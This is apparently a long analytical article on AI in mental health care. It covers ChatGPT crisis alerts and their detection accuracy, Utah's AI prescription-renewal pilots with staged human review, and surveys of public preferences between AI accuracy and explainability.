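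For a billion users, the first detector would need about 47,000 reviewers and the second almost 10,000. OpenAI describes its team as small. At this pace, 100 reviewers could read 24,000 conversations a week, enough to cover less than 2% of the 1.5 million users who may be showing signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI can keep the workload down by reviewing only conversations from people with a linked parent or a trusted contact, by setting a very strict threshold, or both.

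A "true case" in this example is someone who expresses suicidal intent, and most such people will not die by suicide. Altman estimated in 2025 that as many as 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, a guess based on ChatGPT's share of the world's population. If he is roughly right, about one in 1,000 of the users in OpenAI's weekly count die that week. Even a detector that found every statement of intent could not identify which of those users would die.

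### Whether the alerts arrive

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its teenage version launched in August 2026 (Fowler, 2026). On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, in some cases for an hour. No parent received an alert on these accounts. The testers got four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

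OpenAI told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that alerts take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts and that the researchers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The help page now mentions the delay, which Fowler says OpenAI disclosed only after the tests. Even if the delay explains most of the failures, a parent who links the accounts because a child seems to be in danger that evening may get no alerts during the hours they are most needed.

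A strict threshold could also explain the pattern. Waiting for weeks of evidence would prevent many false alarms about teenagers who are joking or writing a story, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time on the night she plans to act. The test can't show whether the threshold was the reason. The software may have failed to flag the conversations, or reviewers may have read them and thought they were fake.

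After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But it named a hotline less often in cases where clinicians thought a crisis resource was needed, in 23% of responses, down from 33%. Referrals to a specific kind of professional also fell, from 68% to 58%. The Institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, but says it has full control over its results.

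Many teenagers would not reach this stage. Testers also spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They hinted that they were younger, for example by mentioning middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. OpenAI's age-prediction software never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

### Earlier systems at Facebook and Crisis Text Line

Facebook faced similar choices in 2017, when it began using software to score posts and comments for suicide risk. Catherine Card, a product manager there, explained in a 2018 company post that the wording of a post could mislead the software because people exaggerate, for example by writing that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. Comments from friends, such as "Are you ok?", were a useful clue, but a private conversation with a chatbot has no comments from friends.

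Facebook's reviewers read what the software flagged and could show the user a helpline or call local emergency services. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. The figure doesn't show how many were in danger or what happened to them. That December, *The New York Times* reported that after Facebook raised the alarm about a woman, she told police she was not suicidal. An officer said she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation. Facebook did not run the system in the European Union because of privacy law.

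Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in crisis, uses software only to decide who gets an answer first. Its model learned from past conversations that people who named a painkiller such as ibuprofen needed an emergency call more often than people who used the word "suicide". A false alarm makes someone else wait a little longer. Everyone who texts wants to talk to a person, so the charity avoids much of the conflict between safety and privacy. A general chatbot can't easily copy this arrangement, because most of its users didn't ask for a person and there would be far too few volunteers for all of them.

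The charity still lost some people's trust over privacy. In January 2022 Politico reported that it had given Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software, anonymised data from its conversations. The charity stopped sharing the data within days.

### Who gains control and who loses it

Alerts shift some control from the user to the operator's reviewers and to a parent or friend. Intervening against a suicidal person's wishes may save her life, but she may have confided in the chatbot because it wouldn't tell anyone. Some teenagers are distressed partly because of the parent who would get the alert.

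Trusted Contact handles this conflict better than most alternatives because the user decides in advance. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that members wanted a way to choose someone "while they were thinking clearly". But the feature leaves out people who never hear of it. NPR's reporter and several other users had received no notice of it, nor had a colleague who opened a new account. It also did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

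The option to nominate a friend may also fail to attract the people who most need it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who thinks this way and has never told anyone about it is unlikely to nominate a friend.

OpenAI could reach these people by alerting someone without prior consent, but then some users might stop confiding in ChatGPT. Suppose that a share x of suicidal users would say nothing if they feared an alert, and that the system leads to an alert for a share s of those who still speak. Each correct alert does an amount of good B. Each person who stays silent loses L, the benefit of a careful reply and a helpline number. Leaving aside the harm from false alarms, alerts do more good than harm only if

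s × (1 − x) × B > x × L

If an alert does as much good as a careful reply (B = L) and the system catches 72% of cases, as the first two detectors in the table do after review, alerts are worthwhile as long as fewer than 42% of suicidal users fall silent. If a small team can review only 2% of cases, that limit drops to about 2%, or 17% if an alert does ten times as much good as a careful reply. A system that rarely acts can therefore do net harm if many people believe that it acts often.

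Nobody seems to have measured x for chatbots, but research on therapy suggests it could be large. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, surveyed clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent gave fear of practical consequences as a reason, chiefly being sent to hospital against their will, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Users might confide more in a chatbot if they knew that the company running it doesn't call the police.

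### Why companies publish so little

The pages where OpenAI and Anthropic describe their crisis detectors don't give the detectors' sensitivity or specificity, or the score at which a conversation goes to a reviewer. OpenAI's compliance rates, such as the 91%, measure how well ChatGPT replies in test conversations. They don't show how many suicidal users the detector misses.

Companies have understandable reasons for not publishing their detection triggers and accuracy. A detailed list of triggers would help people avoid detection, including some who are determined to get instructions for self-harm. Measurements also change as the software does, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Companies rarely learn what happened to a user afterwards, so they can't calculate how many alerts preceded a real attempt. Lawyers may also object, because a company that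 announced 90% sensitivity would be admitting that it misses one suicidal user in ten, and the Raine complaint shows how a family could use internal scores in court.

The first reason justifies keeping the triggers secret, but not withholding the results. A company could publish the number of alerts per million users, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, the time reviewers take, and sensitivity on a test set labelled by outside clinicians, with separate figures for teenagers and for each major language. Users couldn't work out from these figures which words to avoid. Parents could use them to judge how far to rely on the alerts, and publishing them would correct the belief that one dark remark brings the police.

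ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* describes California's move to make chatbots direct suicidal users to emergency help. The resulting law, which covers "companion chatbots", requires operators to publish their protocol for suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. It doesn't require them to estimate how many suicidal users received no referral, so a company could comply fully even if its detector missed most suicidal users.

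## AI prescribing in Utah: withdrawing human review in stages

Companies that prescribe drugs with AI in Utah have to agree with the state on a schedule for human review, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how many conversations a person reads. At first, doctors approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Later they review prescriptions that have already been sent, and finally they check only a sample. Three pilots follow this pattern. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions, Legion Health's will renew psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health's issues first prescriptions for acne.

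The pilots need special permission because Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division won't act against the company for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals, or discipline a doctor who is the named prescriber on a renewal but never deals with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, and the Office can end the agreement at any time.

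Doctronic's pilot went live in January 2026. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The software asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
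4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

A case also goes to a doctor if the answers conflict or there are signs of a complication, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back. The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people misuse them, such as opioids).

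The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners. Eleven are antidepressants, so Utah had let software renew psychiatric medication before Legion applied. Two of the eleven, nortriptyline and doxepin, belong to an older class that is dangerous in overdose, which makes a 90-day supply a risk for a suicidal patient.

### The psychiatric pilot

Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The Utah Department of Commerce confirms that the pilot covers only psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. The pilot excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions and dose changes. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that patients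 must be stable and have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist.

The software must pass a case to a clinician immediately if it detects any of the following:

- suicidal thoughts
- severe side effects
- signs of mania, which antidepressants can trigger in some people
- pregnancy
- a request for human review

These are sensible triggers, but several depend on what the patient chooses to reveal. Most veterans in VHA care who died by suicide had screened negative when asked about suicidal thoughts. A patient who wants her pills today also has a reason to answer "no" if she suspects that "yes" will delay them. Refusing the renewal isn't clearly safer, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. When the software misses a suicidal patient, the main harm is probably that she doesn't get to talk with a clinician.

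Legion had still not started when it announced $17 million in new funding on 2 December. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to begin this year.

Nolla's pilot began in October. It lasts a year and covers first prescriptions for topical acne treatments, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month and describes three stages of review. The table compares these stages with those of the other two pilots.

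| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

### What each stage can show

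Suppose doctors review n prescriptions and find no errors. As with the generative Woebot's replies, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ if the true error rate is r. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for r gives roughly

highest plausible error rate = 3/n

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the error rate had been higher, the chance of seeing at least one error would have been above 95%.

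| Reviews without an error | Stage | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, end of first stage | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic or Legion, end of first stage | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of second stage | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic or Legion, end of second stage | 0.24% |

Whether these limits are low enough depends on how much harm an error could do. Some acne patients could get an unsuitable cream without much harm. But if Legion renewed 50,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of 0.24% would mean 120 wrong renewals of psychiatric drugs.

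To move past each stage, Legion must meet a minimum set by the state. Doctors must agree with its software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With four disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6% after the first stage. With nine, it could be about 1.6% based on the second stage alone. Software with a true agreement rate of only 97% would pass the first stage about one time in eight. Still, these minimums tie the withdrawal of review to results. Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the software as something to measure, but sets no minimum.

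The formula also assumes that every case tests the same thing. Doctronic's first 250 patients are only slightly more than one for each drug on its list, and many drugs may therefore reach the second stage with no reviewed cases. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much stronger check. Legion counts requests rather than patients, so someone who renews three drugs counts three times, even though her answers are hardly three independent tests.

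### Harms that the checks would miss

Only a small share of the reviewed requests would test whether the software catches rare dangers. Suppose 1% of Legion's requests come from people with suicidal thoughts. The 1,250 reviewed requests would then include about 12 such people. Even if the software detected all of them, it could still be missing more than a fifth of suicidal patients overall. The first 250 requests would include only two or three, which is too few to estimate how often the software misses them. A serious drug reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would more likely than not be absent from the 1,250 cases.

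Slow harms are also hard to see in a review of single renewals. An antidepressant may gradually stop working, or a patient may gain weight for a year and never mention it. Each renewal could look reasonable even though the treatment needs to change. The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that renewals are more complex than they look and give doctors a chance to notice worsening illness. Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), so the prescriber may not notice the problem either. One protection is a limit on how many times Doctronic's patients can renew each drug before they must see a clinician.

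The reviewing doctor may also lack the information that would reveal a mistake. If the software never asked about a recent hospital stay, the case summary won't mention one. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic's software should be required to access patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, listed better access to records and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot.

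In the last stage, a new fault could go unnoticed for months. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes errors in 1% of them. A 5% sample would be 50 cases, with about a 60% chance of containing none of the errors. On average, the fault would affect around 25 patients before a reviewer found it. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every interaction, which might catch the fault sooner, unless the second model makes the same mistake.

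### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026 the state released results for the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when doctors still approved every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

- The software recommended renewal in 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other six.
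- A second doctor looked at those six and approved most of them. About two remained that neither doctor approved.
- The software passed 28 to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in about 19 cases and overcautious in nine.

The state's data sheet gives an agreement rate of 91% after the first review and 97% after a second opinion. The higher figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 66 renewals that the first approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

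Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% agreement target. The state told the medical board that doctors agree with Doctronic's software about as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors agree on about 91% of cases, it would be hard for even excellent software to reach 98% agreement with one of them. Agreement may be easier for Legion because it covers a narrower range of drugs and its patients are stable. But Legion could also reach the target because its reviewers become less critical, and no one could tell the difference from the agreement rate alone.

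The safety record so far is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Doctors were approving every renewal, so these results reflect the software and doctors working together, as in the Therabot trial. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

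### Staged release or permanent approval

A fixed rule would require a doctor to approve every prescription for as long as the software was in use. The main argument against it is that it would preserve the shortage the software is supposed to relieve. The state estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. If Doctronic kept referring 28 of every 100 requests to doctors, doctors in the final stage would handle those and a sample of four to seven others, about a third of the number they handle now.

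Patients could also get their medicine sooner. Medical Economics quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't see a doctor for three weeks. Doctronic points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so critics who compare the software with a careful medical review may be setting too high a standard.

For psychiatric care, the access argument is weaker than the state's figure suggests. Legion's patients must already have a psychiatrist, so the pilot can help people without one only if psychiatrists use the time they save to take new patients. Whether they will is unknown, and the required reports on renewals and agreement rates wouldn't show it.

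Doctors have objected both to the plan and to how the state introduced it. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that they had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The board wanted the pilot suspended, but the state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it doesn't justify starting the second. The two sides have since formed a working group.

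Inattentive reviewers are a problem for both approaches. In the first section's review-error model, a doctor who misses most errors adds little protection and, once errors are rare, may introduce more errors than she removes. But staged release also relies on these doctors to show that the software is safe. If they miss two thirds of errors, as physicians did when checking AI drafts of messages, 1,250 reviews with no errors found would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.7%, three times the limit in the table. A long run of correct renewals is also likely to make reviewers less watchful just before the state decides whether to end their review.

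The early patients may also be easier cases than later ones. Doctronic's users have to start the request online and photograph a label, and Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that this could exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. Some of those people may be older, more confused about their medicines or more unwell. If a company later finds ways to reach them, its first 1,250 cases will be a poor guide to how the software handles their requests.

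Changes to the software or the rules cause a similar problem. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now sends to doctors. As with Tessa, evidence from before such a change would apply to a different product. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires a review of all 1,000. With only 100 reviews in that stage, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%, even if reviewers found no errors.

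In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs Doctronic covers low-risk but warns of "scope creep". Doctronic hopes to add weight-loss and diabetes drugs, and the state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three pilots approved in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

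Mello has also criticised the Doctronic contract for leaving it unclear who is accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state seems to have learned from this, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI causes. Nolla's 12 months also start at launch, while Doctronic's started when the parties signed.

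Staged release would be more convincing if the state tested the reviewers and the software separately. It could insert known errors into the cases doctors review and measure how many they catch. It could also have actors or a second program pose as patients who hint at suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. A thousand such tests without a miss would put the miss rate for those scripted cases below about 0.3%. Legion might have to process 100,000 real requests to see a thousand suicidal patients. Real patients would still hide things that no script includes, so the state could let software renew low-risk drugs without a doctor but still require a doctor's approval for cases such as a 90-day supply of nortriptyline.

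## What the public and patients choose when asked to trade accuracy against explanation

Developers, health services and officials made most of the trade-offs described so far. Several research teams have asked the public to choose between more accurate systems and more explainable ones, and the answers seem to conflict. British jurors voted overwhelmingly for accuracy in medical decisions, but respondents to a Danish survey gave explanations about four times as much weight as performance.

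### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, discuss a policy question and vote on it. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, selected to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. Over five days, the juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

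The jurors compared three systems:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A: an expert system, which follows written rules | Below a human expert's | Full: a person can trace the reasoning from start to end |
| B: a random forest | Equal to a human expert's | Partial: a person can see which variables matter but not how |
| C: deep learning | Above a human expert's | None |

The organisers set these levels to make the choice clear, not to describe real products. Jurors voted separately on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and judging whether an offender is likely to reoffend. The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors.

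| Preferred system | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most explainable) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C (most accurate) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The most accurate system received 86% of the votes in the stroke scenario and 92% in the kidney scenario, but no more than 25% in either of the other two scenarios.

Jurors thought that a faster and more accurate stroke diagnosis would save lives, and they had heard that most stroke patients never ask how doctors made the diagnosis. Jurors felt that a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. One said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". They also expected better matching to waste fewer kidneys.

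Jurors saw more use for explanations outside health care. A rejected job applicant who knows the reason can do better next time, and accuracy matters less if there is no single best person for the job. In criminal justice, an explanation might help an offender change and give the authorities and the offender something to discuss. They also worried more about biased data in these two scenarios, and thought explainable systems would make bias easier to find and challenge.

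Ten of the 36 jurors still considered an explanation very or fairly important for a stroke decision, and 13 did for a kidney decision. Some feared that doctors would lose their skills by relying on the system, and some asked who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

The choice of witnesses may have widened the gap between the scenarios. On health, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other topics, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. The results could also depend on who the jurors were. Both juries heard the same evidence on recruitment, but the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The two juries agreed on health.

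A more serious limitation is that jurors had to take each system's accuracy as fact, so they had no reason to worry about a misleading test score like the one in the pneumonia case. Their votes therefore show that most would give up an explanation for the patient in return for a real gain in accuracy, but not that they would trust a black box whose accuracy was in doubt.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a right to an explanation of every AI decision might not serve people's interests, and that policy should vary by field. They also accept, as Rudin argues, that some problems involve no trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

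### What a conjoint survey measures

People who rate features one at a time can call all of them important. A conjoint survey avoids this by asking people to choose between invented products that combine good and bad features. After enough choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature mattered.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, used this method with 1,027 Danish adults, a broadly representative sample. Each person completed 12 tasks. In each task they chose between three AI systems for use in hospitals, or answered "none of these". The systems differed in six features, and the model gave every level of every feature a score. In the standard form of such models, the scores for one system add up to its value, V, and the chance that someone prefers system 1 to system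 2 is

e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂)

A feature's weight is roughly the gap between its best and worst scores, divided by the sum of these gaps for all six features.

| Feature | Preferred level (score) | Least preferred level (score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician (1.90) | AI system (−1.90) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.11) | None (−0.84) | 27.3% |
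| Testing for discrimination | Tested (0.60) | Not tested (−0.60) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.27) | As good as a physician (−0.32) | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.12) | Treatment planning (−0.12) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.06) | Any severity (−0.06) | 1.5% |

Suppose one system performs significantly better than a physician but gives no explanation (a total score of −0.57), while another performs only as well as a physician but is just as explainable (0.79). If the systems are otherwise the same, these average scores predict that about 80% of people would choose the explainable one.

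Responsibility mattered more than explanation and performance combined. The gap between a responsible physician and a responsible AI system was 3.8 points, while the gaps for explanation and performance total about 2.5 points. The average respondent would therefore prefer an unexplained system that performs only as well as a physician, with a physician responsible for the decision, to an excellent and fully explainable system that bears the responsibility itself. The survey didn't tell respondents how often physicians catch an AI's mistakes, so they may have assumed that a responsible physician would catch them reliably. The studies of human review give reason to doubt this.

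Preferences varied little between groups. Performance mattered slightly more to younger, more educated and more hopeful respondents. People with a chronic illness or a recent hospital stay had much the same preferences as everyone else.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people in Singapore about the same six features. Responsibility again carried the most weight (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%).

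### Skin cancer and the wider pattern

In Hekler and Buettner's (2026) *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, patients surveyed about AI for diagnosing skin cancer also gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). Among patients who had used AI before, the weights were 29.5% and 16.0%. Dermatologists in the same survey ranked accuracy above explainability. About 42% of patients would not rely on a system if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it reached its assessment.

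Unlike the Danish survey, this one included an AI that performed worse than the average specialist, so patients could have shown a strong dislike of inaccuracy. However, the system at the lowest level of explainability gave no reasons, and a clinical trial had also failed to show that it looked at biologically relevant parts of the skin. A patient could reject this system because she doubted its accuracy, and the analysis would count that as a preference for explainability.

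Participants in most similar studies favoured accuracy. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments with patients, clinicians or the public. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI they covered. Ten experiments tested both effectiveness and explainability. Effectiveness came first in eight of them, and responsibility came first in the other two, the Danish and Singaporean surveys. Explainability came first in only one of the 28, a study of South African students that did not test effectiveness.

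### Why the answers differ

The weights in a conjoint survey depend on the levels that researchers include. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% but the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. This narrow range of times may have made speed look less important than a wider range would have.

Ploug and colleagues left out systems that perform worse than a physician because they thought hospitals would be unlikely to adopt them. They accept that this probably lowered the weight of performance. Performance would have matched explanation in weight if respondents had scored a worse-than-physician system about 1.4 points below one that equals a physician. That is more than twice the gap between a system that equals a physician and one that is significantly better, but it is plausible for a system that would make a patient's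 care worse.

The Danish respondents also had an option that the jurors lacked. They could choose a system as good as a physician and just as explainable, while the juries' only fully explainable system was worse than a human expert. The closest Danish equivalents of the juries' systems B and C are:

- B: as good as a physician (−0.32) and less explainable than a physician's decision (−0.27), total −0.59
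- C: significantly better than a physician (0.27) and no explanation (−0.84), total −0.57

The Danish scores therefore predict an almost even split between B and C. Jurors and survey respondents read different descriptions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the two groups disagreed less than the headline results imply. Many people may want a full explanation if all they give up is better accuracy than their doctor's, but care much less about a partial one.

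Even so, the jurors preferred C to B by 31 votes to 5 for stroke and 33 to 2 for kidneys. The jurors and the Danish respondents may have differed partly because they received different information. After hearing from a patient waiting for a transplant, a juror could connect "more accurate" with fewer failed operations. The Danish respondents had only phrases such as "somewhat better" and a short introduction, which told them that AI systems are quite good at diagnosis but sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly, and can be difficult to explain. Ploug and colleagues consider the risk of bias from this wording low.

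The jurors also voted on two specific decisions in which a mistake could lead to the loss of a life or an organ, while the Danish survey asked about hospital AI in general. Jurors discussed the question for days before voting, which may have helped them think it through or led them to follow the majority. The juries are better evidence of what people might accept once they understand the trade-off, while the surveys are better evidence of what patients are likely to want when they first hear that a hospital uses AI.

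### Surveys about mental health

No study appears to have asked people to make the juries' choice for a psychiatric decision, such as a diagnosis, a suicide-risk score or a detention. The closest is an Australian choice experiment about apps for heart disease and depression. In *Health consumer preferences for use of AI in healthcare* (Vo, Woode and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,100 people compared apps that differed in accuracy, explanations, doctor involvement, data sharing and funding. Accuracy mattered most, followed by having doctors and AI work together, and explanations generally mattered less. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy came first both for apps that diagnose depression and for apps that help manage it.

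This is the best evidence that the juries' preference for accuracy extends to mental health. But it comes from the general public, and an app that someone chooses to download is very different from a risk score that a hospital calculates without asking the patient. The other two mental health experiments in the review, with 2,108 Germans and 500 South Koreans, tested neither accuracy nor explainability. The South Koreans were willing to pay about $2.31 more a month for a chatbot that showed emotion.

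A survey of 500 American adults seems to show the opposite. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) asked how comfortable people would be with a mental health diagnosis from a program that could not explain it. If the program was right 90% of the time, 77% were uncomfortable, and 58% still were at 98% accuracy. Hekler and Buettner cite these figures as evidence that patients prioritise explainable systems even at the expense of accuracy.

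The survey can't support that conclusion, because it didn't include a less accurate program with an explanation. Many respondents may simply have disliked the idea of a diagnosis from a computer. In a question that did not mention explanations, only 25% were comfortable with AI telling someone they had clinical depression. About 22% were comfortable with the unexplained program when its stated accuracy was 90%, and 40% when it was 98%. Higher stated accuracy therefore seems to have reassured some people even without an explanation.

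The survey also described a doctor who finds no mental health problem and a program that disagrees. The program is right about 80% of the time but gives no reasons. Just over half of respondents said the disagreement would make them question the doctor's assessment. Yet 80% considered it very important to understand which factors affected their own risk. If an error occurred while a mental health professional and the program were working together, 82% would hold the professional responsible.

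Personal experience of mental illness made little difference to comfort with AI. In *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients*, about 29% of the 215 respondents with a history of mental illness were comfortable with AI diagnosing depression in place of a professional, compared with about 33% of the 271 without one. The comparison did not cover explanations, and a history of mental illness can mean anything from a mild depression years ago to repeated detention.

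### What young people and people with depression said about chatbots

*Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops in which 32 young Australians tried Mia, a generative chatbot originally designed for staff in youth mental health services. The participants wanted it to support clinicians rather than replace them, and they expected both accuracy and transparency.

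For these participants, explanations were partly a way to check accuracy. They liked seeing how Mia had interpreted their words, how it got from there to a recommendation, and which research supported each step. They could then judge whether it had interpreted them correctly. This is a stronger reason for wanting explanations than the jurors had, because users know things about their own lives that tests of average accuracy don't cover. A user can, for example, correct a chatbot that mistakes grief for depression. But the reasoning that any generative chatbot displays may not be what produced its recommendation.

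Some participants feared that a discouraging prediction about their mental health could upset people and put them off seeking help. Most still thought that hiding such information was disempowering and unethical. One said they would be "a bit annoyed" to learn that clinicians could see information that users could not. SilverCloud's investigators, by contrast, told supporters not to share predictions with patients.

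Explanations were less prominent in a study of people with depression. Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health: Values and Harms from Lived Experiences of Depression*, interviewed 17 people while they used Zenny, a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for tasks such as setting goals or finding a new therapist. The researchers identified five things participants valued: information, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and help in a crisis. Explainability was not among them, perhaps because someone who asks for ideas about leaving the house more often can judge the suggestions directly. The researchers didn't ask anyone to rank these values or give one up for another, so the absence of explainability from the list doesn't mean that participants would refuse an explanation.

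### Which of the juries' scenarios psychiatry resembles

The jurors' reasons are probably a better guide to mental health than their preference for accuracy in "health care". They favoured accuracy when a decision was urgent and the patient could do little with an explanation. A patient whose therapy is not working is more like the rejected job applicant, because she may be able to change something or point out a mistake if she learns why a model predicts she will do badly. The jurors' concern about subjective data also applies to psychiatric diagnosis.

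Detention is most like the criminal justice scenario, where only eight of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. In both, someone's freedom is at stake, and an explanation gives them something to challenge. Detecting a suicidal crisis is harder to classify because it can be as urgent as a stroke, but a false alarm may bring the police to the person's door. Jurors applying the same reasoning might want the most accurate system to raise the alarm and a more explainable one to justify keeping someone in hospital. Their votes could also depend on whether the witnesses included someone who had been wrongly detained or someone who had lost a relative to suicide.

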